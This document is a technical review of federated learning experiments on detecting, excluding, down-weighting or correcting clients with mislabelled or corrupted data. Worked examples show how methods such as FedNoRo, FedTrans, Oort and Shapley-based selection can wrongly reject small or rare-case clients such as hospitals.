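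### When almost every label is wrong

Excluding a client discards much less useful data when its labels are extremely noisy. In *Federated Learning with Extremely Noisy Clients via Negative Distillation*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained with ten clients, two of which had 99% wrong labels, and varied the weight of one client at a time. The best weight for a noisy client was zero, and even a very small weight was worse. In another test, 5 of 20 clients had 99% wrong labels, and excluding the clients that the server identified as extremely noisy raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.3% to 80.0%.

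This is consistent with Scott and Zhang's result that the best weight is above zero for any flip rate below one half. With ten classes and 99% noise, the correct label appears 1% of the time and each wrong label 11% of the time, so the labels are worse than random guesses. The case for excluding clients rather than down-weighting them is strongest for clients like these.

### What the experiments show about small clients

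Tsai and colleagues also trained on five dataset sizes, giving every client the same number of images each time. Larger datasets gave higher accuracy and faster convergence, and below a certain size training failed. The paper does not give the five sizes or the threshold. Since the datasets of all 100 clients shrank together, the failure shows that the federation as a whole had too little data, not that a single client with 30 examples is useless when the others have hundreds.

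Their exclusion tests used clients of equal size, so they cannot show whether a small mislabelled client is worth excluding. None of the experiments above varies client size and noise rate independently while comparing exclusion with full participation. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (Peng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) varied client size at a fixed noise rate by splitting the same 50,000 images among 10 to 100 clients. Its method, which weights each example by the estimated probability that its label is correct, outperformed the alternatives throughout this range. But 40% of the labels were wrong at every client, so there were no clean clients to train on instead.

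If the server weights clients by size, m in the calculation for systematic errors becomes the noisy clients' share of the examples rather than of the clients. The smallest heart-disease hospital has 6% of the examples, so even if it mislabelled every patient with a common condition, the correct labels from the other hospitals would far outnumber its mistakes. Excluding it would do little for average accuracy. But if it treats most of the patients with a rare condition, its labels could be the majority for that condition. Excluding it could then greatly improve accuracy on that condition if those labels are wrong, or greatly reduce it if they are correct.

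### Three scores for choosing clients

Tsai and colleagues propose three client scores for a server that does not know which clients are mislabelled. The size score rescales the number of examples so that the smallest client gets 0 and the largest gets 1. The four heart-disease hospitals would score 1, 0.84, 0.33 and 0. The quality score is the accuracy of each client's locally trained model on the server's test data, rescaled in the same way. The fairness score rises by a fixed β ≥ 1 every round and drops by 1 after each round in which the client took part, so clients that have waited longest score highest.

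The server shortlists the available clients with the highest fairness scores. The length of the shortlist is

the larger of N and A × (α₁ × variance of the quality scores + α₂)

where N is the maximum number of participants, A is the number of available clients, and α₁ and α₂ are settings. When quality varies a lot, the shortlist grows, and clients with high quality scores can get in even if they took part recently. Tsai and colleagues do not explain how the size score affects the final choice, and they do not test the complete method in training.

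Tsai and colleagues tested the quality score on 100 clients with 500 images each. The score fell as the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 90%, and it generally rose with the number of classes a client held. On CIFAR-10 it dipped for clients with about eight classes, which they attribute to having too few images per class. With 1,000 images per client, the upward trend returned. A low score can therefore also mean that a client has too little data.

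Another problem with the rescaling is that it hides how much the clients' accuracies differ. If the accuracies are spread evenly between 90% and 91%, the rescaled scores have the same variance as if the accuracies ran from 10% to 90%, so the server would put the same emphasis on quality in both cases.

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the quality score cannot distinguish label skew from mislabelling. For example, a client with correctly labelled images of only three classes can produce a model that scores at most about 30% on a balanced ten-class test. A client with images of all ten classes but shifted labels on seven would also score about 30% if its model learned those labels perfectly. Based on their exclusion tests, it seems better to keep the first client and exclude the second, at least when many other clients have the same mislabelling. They chose to favour quality when scores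 vary widely, but concede that this may be wrong when label skew causes the variation.

Confusing unusual clients with mislabelled ones can greatly reduce accuracy. *AntiFLipper* (2025) describes an experiment in which a detector excluded 16 of 20 honest clients with skewed class mixes. A corrected version that excluded almost none of them raised accuracy from 40.7% to 66.5%.

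## Experiments on finding noisy clients without seeing their data

A server that cannot see a client's data has to judge the data's quality from measurements such as the client's loss, gradients or model accuracy on trusted examples. These measurements all depend on more than data quality, so each leads the server to misjudge some honest clients.

### Average loss

For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Suppose the model makes a yes-or-no diagnosis and gives the correct answer a probability of 90%. A client with clean labels then has an average loss of 0.11, and a client with one label in five flipped has an average loss of 0.55. Filters that exclude high-loss clients rely on this difference. But a hospital with correct labels also has an average loss of 0.55 if its patients are unusual and the model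 gives the correct answer a probability of only 58%.

Other methods seek out high-loss clients. Lakas and Ferrag (2026), in *VARS-FL*, describe two of them, Power-of-Choice and Oort. Power-of-Choice favours clients with high loss because the model may not yet have learned what their data can teach. Oort combines loss with dataset size and, in its full version, the speed of the client's hardware. Its data score for a client with n examples is

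n × √(average of the squared losses)

Squaring gives extra weight to a few very large losses, which wrong labels produce. In the example above, the client with flipped labels has a root-mean-square loss of 1.03, while the hospital with unusual patients has 0.55 if its losses are all equal. Oort would therefore rank the mislabelled client higher, even though the two average losses are the same. The factor n also lowers the scores of small clients. With equal losses, the heart-disease hospital with 30 examples would score 15% as much as the one with 199.

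Wilhelm, Yilmaz and Kao (2026), in *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding*, tested Oort when some clients had noisy data. They divided CIFAR-10 among 30 simulated data centres with slightly different class mixes, and ten took part in each round. At six of the 30, they added strong random noise to every image (standard deviation 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1) and left the labels unchanged. Random selection would pick two of these six per round on average. Oort consistently selected them more often than that, and its accuracy suffered. Wilhelm and colleagues report the selection counts and accuracies only in charts.

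In *FedTrans*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report accuracy for a similar comparison that includes wrong labels. They split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples at 30 of them. With a mixture of label errors at each noisy client, Oort reached 56.8%, compared with 66.4% for FedAvg with random selection. With corrupted images instead of labels, the gap was smaller, with Oort at 65.8% and FedAvg at 69.2%.

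Selecting clients with high loss can work when their labels are correct. Lakas and Ferrag trained a model to recognise normal traffic and 14 kinds of network attack on 100 clients with no added noise. Power-of-Choice reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for random selection. Oort averaged only 68.7% and varied widely between runs. In one run, the model trained with Oort detected 84% of "uploading" attacks, compared with 15% under random selection, but it missed every "backdoor" attack, while random selection caught 90% of them. The high-loss clients had useful data, but Oort's selection of them made the model lose some of what it had already learned.

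### Loss for each class

*FedNoRo* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argues that average loss fails to identify noisy clients mainly because some classes are rarer and harder than others. In its example of a cancer hospital and a general hospital, most patients across the federation are healthy, so the shared model has a higher loss on malignant cases. The cancer hospital looks noisy because it has more of these cases.

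Suppose the shared model's average loss on correctly labelled scans is 0.2 for healthy patients and 1.0 for malignant cases. A third hospital has many wrong labels, which raise these losses to 0.4 and 1.8.

| Hospital | Scans labelled malignant | Loss, healthy | Loss, malignant | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, clean labels | 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Cancer, clean labels | 60% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
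| General, wrong labels | 20% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.68 |

The average cannot separate the last two hospitals, but the class losses can. FedNoRo uses them as follows.

1. The clients train a shared model for 10 or 20 rounds with FedAvg. During local training, each client adds the logarithm of each class's share of its data to the model's outputs, a correction called logit adjustment, so that the model does not simply favour the common classes.
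2. Each client calculates the model's average loss on each class it holds and sends these numbers to the server.
3. If a client has no examples of a class, the server fills the gap with the lowest loss that any client reported for that class. The reasoning is that a client without a class cannot have mislabelled examples of it.
4. The server rescales the losses for each class so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This stops the hardest classes from dominating.
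5. It fits a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions to the clients' lists of losses, and labels the group with the higher losses noisy.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 67,969 brain scans showing five types of bleeding, with 70% of the scans divided among 20 clients. To create realistic errors, they trained a separate network on each noisy client's data. They mislabelled mostly the scans that were difficult for the network to classify, usually giving each one the wrong label that the network rated most probable. Between 30% and 50% of the labels at each noisy client were wrong.

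The next table converts the reported precision and recall into approximate numbers of clients. Some entries are averages over 10,000 runs of the last step, each from a different random starting point. The first two rows show signals from earlier methods.

| Signal | Noisy clients found, of 6 | Clean clients flagged, of 14 | Noisy clients found, of 8 | Clean clients flagged, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
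| Complexity of the model's predictions | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Model's confidence | 1 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Average loss | 5.7 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Average loss, with logit adjustment | 6 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| Loss per class only | 5.8 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Loss per class, with adjustment and rescaling | 6.0 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 0 |

Using average loss wrongly flagged about a third of the clean clients as noisy, and averaging the loss separately for each class nearly eliminated this mistake. However, the comparison uses one division of the data for each noise setting, and the 10,000 repeats vary only the clustering.

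FedNoRo assumes that correctly labelled examples of a class look much the same across clients. Wu and colleagues defend this assumption for medical scans, arguing that hospitals follow standard imaging protocols. A hospital that treats an unusual form of a common disease would break the assumption, because its loss on that class would be high even if its labels were correct.

The rule for missing classes can also count against hospitals with rare cases. Suppose only two of 20 hospitals treat a disease, and their losses on it are 0.50 and 0.52. The server fills in 0.50 for the other 18. After rescaling, the hospital with 0.52 gets a 1 and the other 19 get a 0, although the two hospitals that treat the disease barely differ. If only one hospital treats the disease, all 20 values are the same and the rescaling formula divides zero by zero. The experiments did not test either case, because each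 client had a 90% chance of holding any given class of brain scan.

A small client is also more likely to have an extreme value. If it has two examples of a class and another client has 200, the random error in its average loss is ten times as large. Wu and colleagues do not report detection rates by client size, although their clients differed in size.

FedNoRo keeps the clients it flags as noisy, so a clean client flagged by mistake still contributes to training. Flagged clients train partly on the shared model's predictions instead of their own labels, and the server gives their models less weight the further they are from the nearest clean client's model. The most distant flagged client still keeps 37% of the weight of a clean client of the same size. With eight noisy clients, this method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 70.7%, compared with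 69.7% for training on the clean clients alone and 66.6% for treating all clients the same.

### Gradient norms in the first round

The norm of a gradient measures how strongly a batch of examples would change the model. Li, Funk and colleagues (2024) found in *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* that blurred or distorted images produce a different pattern of norms from clean ones, and the difference is visible in the first round. Their method, FedNS, classifies the clients using only that round.

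Each client records the norm of the model's last-layer gradient for each batch. The server sorts the clients into two clusters by these norms and labels the cluster with the higher norms as clean. In later rounds, it multiplies clean clients' updates by a factor α and the others' by a smaller factor β.

In the main experiments, 5 clients had clean images and 15 had images that were all heavily blurred or altered in contrast. When every client had a similar mix of classes, the noisy clients reduced FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.14% to 78.62%. Adding FedNS raised it to 81.67%. FedNS improved FedNova more, raising its accuracy from 81.45% to 88.65%. FedNova is a variant of FedAvg that corrects for differences in the number of local training steps.

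In most configurations, FedNS classified between 90% and 100% of the 20 clients correctly. Its accuracy depended on the batch size and how the norm was calculated. With the best settings it made no mistakes, but with one image per batch its accuracy fell to 85% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on a set of tissue images. Li and colleagues do not say how many of the misclassified clients were clean.

They also varied β while keeping α at 2; setting β to 0 excludes the flagged clients. With similar clients, accuracy was 82.8% when β was 0 and 88.7% when it was 0.3. With different class mixes, accuracy was 75.3% and 88.3% respectively, and exclusion did worse than ordinary FedNova, which reached 82.2%. Exclusion left only a quarter of the data, so a large drop in accuracy is plausible. But the formula does not rescale the weights to add up to one, so setting β to 0 also halves the overall size of the update,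 and slower training may explain part of the drop.

With batches of 16, the 30-example hospital would report only two gradient norms to FedNS, while a client with an even share of CIFAR-10 would report 157. With batches of 32, the hospital would report only one, so the server couldn't tell how much its norms vary.

FedNS may be less likely than loss-based filtering to mistake rare data for noise, because it scores clients in the first round, when the model has not yet learned the common cases either. Honest clients with easy or uniform data may be most at risk of being mistaken for noisy ones. If nearly every patient at a clinic is healthy, the model can fit the clinic's examples quickly, which makes the gradients small, and FedNS treats small gradients as a sign of noise. Li and colleagues did not test this.

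Wilhelm and colleagues' fix for Oort also uses low gradient norms as a sign of noise. In one initial round, the server calculates every client's Oort score, using gradient norms in place of losses. It then permanently excludes any client that scores below a fraction c of the highest score. With c at 0.5, the filter identified the noisy clients, and both Oort and random selection trained faster and reached higher accuracy.

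However, the score still includes the factor n. If the four heart-disease hospitals had equally good data and the same typical gradient norm, their scores would be proportional to 199, 172, 85 and 30. The cut-off would be 99.5, so the server would exclude the two smallest hospitals solely because of their size. To be kept, the smallest would need gradients 3.3 times as large as the biggest hospital's. Dividing the score by n would remove this problem. Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that choosing c in practice would require a small, representative sample of data, so their method may also need a reference set.

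### Accuracy on a reference set

Yang and colleagues propose FedTrans, which evaluates clients using a balanced reference set of 200 correctly labelled images and combines two kinds of evidence.

The first is each client's record on the reference set. In every round, the server tests the participants' models and gives a client a 1 if its model's accuracy is above that round's average and a 0 otherwise. Some rounds are more informative than others, so the method also estimates how much to trust each round.

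The other kind of evidence is the client's model. The server creates artificial clients from the reference set, some with the correct labels and some with every label wrong, and trains a model for each. A small neural network learns to tell the two groups apart from the parameters in the models' last layers, then rates the real clients. FedTrans adjusts this network and the estimates from the test records until they agree. The server then leaves out any client whose estimated probability of being useful is below 0.5.

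In the experiment with 100 clients, FedTrans reached 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.4% for FedAvg, when each noisy client had one of three kinds of label error. With a mixture of label and image faults across the clients, FedTrans identified about 85% of noisy clients and wrongly excluded about 1% of clean ones. This is one of the few direct measurements of wrongful exclusion.

FedTrans could keep an average of 99% of clean clients and still make a serious mistake, such as always excluding a clean client that is the only one with a rare class. About 70 of the clients were clean, so excluding just that one every time would keep 98.6% of them, which rounds to 99%.

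The above-average test, like Tsai and colleagues' quality score, puts clients with few classes at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues also tested FedTrans with only two classes per client. It still beat FedAvg under all six kinds of noise, by between 1.5 and 10.5 points, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many clean clients it excluded in that setting. Half the clean clients could score below average simply because their two classes are harder.

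VARS-FL uses a reference set to choose which clients take part, not to remove noisy ones. After each round, Lakas and Ferrag's server measures how much the loss on the reference set falls when it replaces the shared model with a client's model. If the loss rises, the client gets no credit. The server divides the result by the best client's in that round to get a quality score, then calculates

reputation = (average of the last five quality scores) × ln(1 + number of rounds taken part in)

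After 15 rounds of random selection, it fills the ten places in each round with the seven clients that have the best reputations and three chosen at random.

The clients in this experiment had between 426 and 5,152 examples and between 1 and 15 classes. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with random selection to 81.9%. In the run for which Lakas and Ferrag list results by class, detection improved for several difficult attacks, including ransomware, where it rose from 39% to 64%. Detection of the rarest class, which made up 0.1% of the training data, rose from 10% to 23%. Detection of backdoor attacks fell from 90% to 79%, which Lakas and Ferrag attribute to low scores for clients whose data the model already handled well.

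The reputation formula favours clients that the server happened to pick early. A client with a quality of 0.5 and ten rounds of participation has a reputation of 1.2, while a client with a perfect quality of 1 and one round has 0.7. About a fifth of clients take no part in the first 15 rounds, and after that they must wait for one of the three random places.

A client with a rare class also gets little credit if that class is rare in the reference set. Suppose the client's model reduces the loss on this class by 2. If the class makes up 0.1% of the reference set, the overall loss falls by only 0.002, and a slightly higher loss on other classes would cancel the gain. If the reference set has equal numbers of examples from all 15 classes, the same improvement reduces the overall loss by 0.13.

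Lakas and Ferrag tried both kinds of reference set, one with 110,407 examples in natural proportions and one with 150 examples from each class. Accuracy was 81.9% with the first and 81.6% with the second. They argue that class balance hardly matters because the score is the difference between two losses on the same set, so any bias cancels. But that difference is still an average weighted by each class's share of the set. The similar accuracies may instead mean that few clients depended on a rare class for their score. Lakas and Ferrag acknowledge that their method may undervalue classes missing from the reference set.

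### When the reference set is mislabelled

Reference sets can also contain wrong labels. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dawid-Skene-model-based label-noise mitigation for federated learning*, added label errors to the server's reference set and tested three methods that rely on it, including Morafah and colleagues' client pruning. All three lost accuracy as the errors increased.

Random label errors in the reference set mainly make clients harder to tell apart. If 20% of the labels in a two-class set are flipped, a model with 90% true accuracy appears to have 74%, and one with 70% appears to have 62%. The ranking is still right on average, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, so the server needs more reference examples to detect it.

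Systematic errors in the server's labels can reverse the ranking of clients. Suppose the server and some clients get their labels from the same faulty software, which records 60% of the cases of one disease as another. On that disease, a model that diagnoses every patient correctly scores 40%, while one that has learned the software's mistake scores 60%, so the server would exclude the accurate client.

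Dong and colleagues' alternative, FedDS, needs only unlabelled examples. It adapts the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining the judgements of several fallible raters. Each client's model labels the server's examples. The server estimates the true labels from these predictions, then uses them to estimate how often each client's model mislabels one class as another. It repeats the two steps until the estimates converge. Each client's weight is proportional to its model's estimated accuracy, averaged over all classes.

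In tests where clients' noise rates ranged from 10% to 100%, FedDS reached 59.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random errors, while weighting all clients equally reached 55.2%. When the errors were confusions between similar classes, FedDS reached 58.7% and equal weighting 53.8%. Against two methods that had a correctly labelled reference set, FedDS ranked first in three of nine comparisons and second in the other six.

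This approach relies on agreement between clients instead of the server's labels. The estimates assume that clients' errors are independent, so an error that most clients share can become the estimated label. If nine models classify a rare condition as normal and only the tenth identifies it correctly, the server will probably mark the tenth as wrong. Averaging over classes does not help, because the estimated labels may include no cases of the rare condition.

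FedDS only reduces the client's weight, so the client still takes part. The weights ignore dataset size, so a client with 30 ordinary examples gets the same weight as a large client if their models are equally accurate.

### Shapley values

A server can also test how much each client adds to different combinations of the others. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the credit for a joint result in this way. A client's Shapley value is the average improvement in the result when it joins, taken over all possible orders in which the clients could join one at a time.

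Suppose that hospitals A and B treat the same common conditions, C treats a less common one, and the accuracies are as follows.

| Hospitals taking part | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A only, or B only | 80% |
| C only | 55% |
| A and B | 82% |
| A and C, or B and C | 90% |
| All three | 91% |

Three hospitals can join in six orders. Hospital C adds 5 points in the two orders where it joins first, 10 in the two where it joins second and 9 in the two where it joins last. Its Shapley value is the average, (5 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 9 + 9)/6 = 8 points. The same calculation gives A and B 16.5 points each. The three values add up to 41 points, the total improvement from 50% to 91%.

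Removing one hospital at a time gives a different ranking. Accuracy falls by 9 points without C but by only 1 without A or B alone. The Shapley value gives A and B credit for the knowledge they share, so a server would not treat both as dispensable. But it ranks C last, although C is the hardest for the others to replace, so a server that keeps the clients with the highest Shapley values could drop C.

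*Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values in SBRO-FL, a system where clients name a price for taking part. In each round, the server averages the models from every possible combination of participants and measures the accuracy of each averaged model on a validation set. With five participants there are 31 combinations, but with 20 there are more than a million, so exact calculation is practical only for small groups.

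A client with a positive Shapley value gains reputation, and gains more if its share of the credit is large compared with its share of the total price. A client with a value of zero or less loses reputation, and the penalty grows with each poor result in its last five rounds. The server then picks the group it can afford with the highest total reputation score. It halves a client's score for each of the last five rounds in which that client took part, to give other clients a better chance of being chosen.

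Fei and colleagues gave 40 clients 250 images each and changed between 60% and 90% of the labels at 32 of the clients. The budget covered four or five clients per round.

| Images | Everyone takes part | Random selection | SBRO-FL | Random selection from the 8 clean clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.3% | 49.2% | 58.5% | 61.2% |
| House numbers | 56.0% | 66.2% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| Handwritten letters | 77.8% | 78.4% | 81.7% | 85.2% |
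| Clothing | 79.7% | 82.9% | 86.0% | 85.9% |

SBRO-FL came within three points of selecting only clean clients on three of the four datasets. It beat clean-only selection on the clothing images, and Fei and colleagues suggest this was because it learned something useful from noisy clients. But the margin was only 0.1 points, and they checked its stability over the last 20 rounds rather than over repeated runs.

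If a small client's true contribution is close to zero, whether its measured value is positive depends on chance, so the client will often be penalised unfairly. The combinations also give every model equal weight, which exaggerates the harm from a small client's sampling noise. When the server tests the hospitals with 199 and 30 examples together, the smaller one makes up half of the average, compared with 13% under size weighting. A client with a rare class has the same difficulty as under VARS-FL. If 2% of the validation patients have a disease, recognising all of them adds at most 2 points.

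### What the experiments counted

Most of these experiments measure success by the final model's accuracy on a shared test set. The table shows what each one varied and whether it counted the clean clients that the server wrongly rejected.

| Study | Clients | Noisy clients | Type of noise | Count of wrongly rejected clean clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | 30, slightly different class mixes | 6 | Images | Chart of selections only |
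| Wu and colleagues | 20, different sizes and class mixes | 4 to 12 | Labels | Yes, as precision |
| Li and colleagues (FedNS) | 20 in most tests | 15 in most tests | Mostly images | No, only overall detection accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues | 100, different class mixes | 30 in most tests | Labels and images | Yes, about 1% |
| Lakas and Ferrag | 100, with 426 to 5,152 examples | None added | None added | Not applicable |
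| Dong and colleagues | 100, similar or different class mixes | All, at different rates | Labels | Not applicable, since it only changes weights |
| Fei and colleagues | 40, with 250 examples each | 32 | Labels | No |

None of these seven studies reports false exclusions by client size or by how rare a client's classes are, and neither does the evaluation of Tsai and colleagues' three-score method. The low overall false-exclusion rates for FedNoRo and FedTrans are encouraging for typical clean clients, but they do not show whether these methods would wrongly exclude a hospital that has 30 patients or the only cases of a disease.

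The experiments also include too few clean clients to show how often detectors wrongly flag small ones. In one setting, FedNoRo wrongly flagged none of the 12 clean clients. If mistakes at different clients are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 22% of clean clients would still produce that result one time in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate for small clean clients is below 5% would take at least 59 such clients, with none wrongly flagged.

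Lakas and Ferrag's federation would be a good starting point for such a test because its clients already differ widely in size and number of classes. Researchers could mislabel some clients' data, run several detectors, and record which clean clients each one rejects.

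## Experiments that keep doubtful clients and limit their noise

A server can keep a doubtful client and still limit the effect of its noise. The client can discard or correct individual examples, the server can give the client less weight, or the client can keep its own model that is only partly tied to the shared one. Discarding, correcting and down-weighting still require a way to tell wrong labels from rare cases.

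### Discarding examples inside the client

A hospital with a coding fault usually also has many correct labels. *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning* (Tuor, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for each client to remove only its bad examples.

1. Whoever wants the model trains a benchmark model on part of a small reference set, then records its loss on each of the remaining trusted examples.
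2. Each client runs the benchmark model on its own data and sends the server the loss of every example.
3. The server pools these losses and looks for a cut-off. It picks the one that makes the clients' losses below the cut-off most similar to the losses on the trusted examples, as measured by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
4. Each client discards its examples above the cut-off and takes part in size-weighted FedAvg with the rest.

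Suppose losses on the trusted examples are spread evenly from 0 to 2. Half of the clients' examples have losses spread the same way, and the other half are mislabelled and have losses from 3 to 5. Any cut-off between 2 and 3 removes exactly the mislabelled examples and leaves the clients' losses with the same distribution as the trusted ones.

Tuor and colleagues tested the method on handwritten characters from 62 classes, with 370 clients that each held one writer's work. In one test, three-quarters of the clients mislabelled about half their examples, so about 37.5% of all labels were wrong. Discarding high-loss examples gave almost the same accuracy as training without any noise. Excluding the faulty clients would have discarded about as many correct labels as wrong ones, although they did not test this. In other tests, 75% of the images came from unrelated collections, such as photographs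 of clothing among house numbers. The largest gain over training on all the data was 25%.

The method worked about as well when the reference set shrank from 5% of the original data to 1%, or roughly 11 images per class. But it applies one cut-off to every client and class, which puts rare cases at risk. In the example above, suppose a rare disease accounts for 2% of correctly labelled examples, both at the clients and in the reference set, and these cases have losses from 3 to 5. The best cut-off then discards about 96% of the clients' correctly labelled rare cases, even though the reference set includes the disease in its natural proportion.

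### Why low loss is a poor guide to minority classes

Other methods also treat low-loss examples as clean, often using the client's own model instead of a benchmark. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Cautiously in Federated Learning with Noisy and Heterogeneous Clients*, show that this fails when a client's dataset is small and its classes are unbalanced. A model trained on few examples does badly on new ones, and worst on the class it has seen least, so correct and incorrect labels in that class can both have high losses.

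Suppose a hospital has mostly healthy patients, and its model assigns a 20% probability of malignancy to a malignant scan and 5% to a healthy one.

| True condition | Recorded label | Probability the model gives the recorded label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | 95% | 0.05 |
| Healthy | Malignant | 5% | 3.00 |
| Malignant | Malignant | 20% | 1.61 |
| Malignant | Healthy | 80% | 0.22 |

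A cut-off of 1 would discard the correctly labelled malignant scan and keep the one mislabelled as healthy. A separate cut-off for scans labelled malignant would work here, because 1.61 is well below 3.00. But in Wu and colleagues' illustration, losses separated correct from incorrect labels only in the majority class.

Their method, FedCNI, uses the network's features, which are the numbers it computes just before its final layer. For each class, the client averages the features of the examples with that label to form a prototype. It then measures each example's similarity to its class's prototype, fits two bell curves to the similarities, and treats the less similar group as mislabelled. In the same illustration, this worked for the majority and the minority class.

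The client keeps the suspect examples. It gives each one the label of the nearest prototype if the match is strong enough, and otherwise leaves the label unchanged. The required strength is lower for classes that are harder for the model. After 15 rounds, the server weights clients by their number of examples judged clean instead of their total number of examples.

Wu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients with different class mixes and noise rates centred on 40%. With random label errors, FedCNI reached 78.5% accuracy and FedAvg 63.3%. Two methods that rely on low losses, FedCorr and RoFL, reached 61.2% and 65.9%. The differences were smaller on a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, where FedCNI reached 74.3%, RoFL 73.3%, FedCorr 72.4% and FedAvg 68.3%.

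FedCNI also changes how clients relabel, augment and weight their data, so these gaps do not measure the benefit of prototypes alone. Leaving out the relabelling step cut accuracy from 78.1% to 73.7% in one test. Wu and colleagues do not report accuracy on minority classes.

The clients also had 2,500 images each on average, far more than the smallest hospitals have. If a client has only one example of a class, the prototype is that example, so the similarity is perfect even if the label is wrong. With one correct and one incorrect example, both are usually about equally similar to their average. With two correct examples and one unrelated wrong one, the similarities are about 0.89 and 0.45, a clear difference, but three numbers are too few to fit two bell curves reliably. If two of the three labels are wrong in the same way, the correct example is the one that appears mislabeled.

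### Correcting labels during training

*Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents MaskedOptim, a six-step method that learns the labels at suspect clients along with the model.

1. All clients train together for 30 rounds. The server then uses their average loss on each class to sort them into a clean and a noisy group, as in FedNoRo.
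2. Clean clients continue with ordinary training.
3. Each noisy client gives every example an adjustable label, which is a set of class probabilities that starts almost entirely on the recorded class.
4. The client changes its model and the adjustable labels together to reduce three penalties. The main one is for disagreement between the model and the adjustable label. Another, with half the weight, is for moving the label away from the recorded class. The last, with a tenth of the weight, is for indecisive predictions, and a mask restricts it to the 80% of examples in each batch with the lowest losses.
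5. After five passes over its data, the client averages the model's prediction and the adjustable label to get a corrected label.
6. The client mixes 80% of its new model with 20% of the shared model it received, and the server combines the clients' models using the geometric median.

This procedure can erase a correct diagnosis. Suppose a hospital in the noisy group has correctly recorded a rare disease, but the model has never seen the disease and gives it a probability of 1%, with 99% for healthy. Let y be the adjustable label's probability for the disease. If the model's prediction stays fixed, the penalties that depend on y are

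−y ln(0.01) − (1 − y) ln(0.99) − 0.5 ln(y)

and they are lowest when y = 0.5/ln(99), or about 0.11. Averaging this with the model's 0.01 gives the disease a probability of 6%, so the corrected label is "healthy". By the same calculation, the diagnosis survives only if the model gives it a probability of at least about 32%.

The prediction changes during training because the client also trains its model on the adjustable labels, which start at the recorded diagnosis. With enough cases, the model may learn the disease before the labels drift from that diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues did not test a rare class, since every class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. The method also cannot correct a hospital's records that list patients with a rare disease as healthy if no client has correctly labelled cases, because the model has had no chance to learn the disease.

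Jiang and colleagues tested several filtering rules on the same data. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. For random errors, the noise rate rose steadily from zero at the first client to 40% or 80% at the last. For human errors, they used a version of CIFAR-10 in which annotators had mislabelled about 40% of the images. The table shows recall averaged over the ten classes, in percent. Co-teaching trains two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other.

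| Method | Random errors, up to 40% | Random errors, up to 80% | Human errors, different class mixes | Human errors, same class mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 63.0 | 45.3 | 73.4 | 87.3 |
| Krum | 36.3 | 28.4 | 36.8 | 72.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 61.0 | 42.8 | 65.7 | 85.9 |
| Co-teaching | 66.4 | 43.9 | 61.6 | 84.6 |
| FedNoRo | 70.8 | 57.4 | 81.3 | 87.2 |
| MaskedOptim | 71.3 | 61.7 | 81.4 | 87.8 |

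With human errors, Krum scored 15 points below FedAvg when clients had the same class mix and 37 points below when their class mixes differed. Co-teaching's gap grew from 3 points to 12, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that low losses are a poor guide when classes are unbalanced.

MaskedOptim beat FedNoRo by 4.3 points under the heaviest noise but by less than one point in the other three settings. Both methods detect noisy clients the same way, so most of the improvement over FedAvg probably does not come from correcting labels. On news articles with up to 80% wrong labels, MaskedOptim's F1 score was 57.3%, slightly below FedAvg's 58.8%.

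In a separate test, replacing the geometric median with an ordinary average raised MaskedOptim's recall from 71.3% to 71.8% but lowered its precision from 73.4% to 72.6%. Jiang and colleagues did not test excluding the clients they had flagged, so their results do not show whether correction works better than exclusion.

### Weighting by size and quality together

A server can also leave the labels alone and reduce a noisy client's weight. In Li, Fu and colleagues (2021), *Federated Noisy Client Learning*, the proposed method, Fed-NCL, combines dataset size with the shared model's average loss on the client's data. If sₖ is client k's share of all examples and Qₖ is its average loss, its quality share is

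qₖ = (1/Qₖ) / (1/Q₁ + 1/Q₂ + … + 1/Q_K)

and its weight is proportional to

exp(sₖ + βqₖ)

The number β sets how much quality matters compared with size.

Suppose a clean client has 30 examples and a noisy one has 199, with one in five mislabeled. Their average losses are 0.11 and 0.55, as in the earlier diagnosis example. The small client has 13% of the examples and 83% of the quality. With β at 1, its exponent is 0.13 + 0.83 = 0.96, and the large client's is 0.87 + 0.17 = 1.04, so the small client gets 48% of the weight.

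The last column of the table reverses the losses. The small client now has correct labels but unusual patients, and the large client has clean data.

| Weighting | Weight of a small clean client beside a large noisy one | Weight of a small client with rare data beside a large clean one |
|---|---|---|
| By size | 13% | 13% |
| Fed-NCL, β = 0 | 32% | 32% |
| Fed-NCL, β = 1 | 48% | 20% |
| Fed-NCL, β = 2 | 64% | 11% |
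| Fed-NCL, β = 5 | 93% | 2% |

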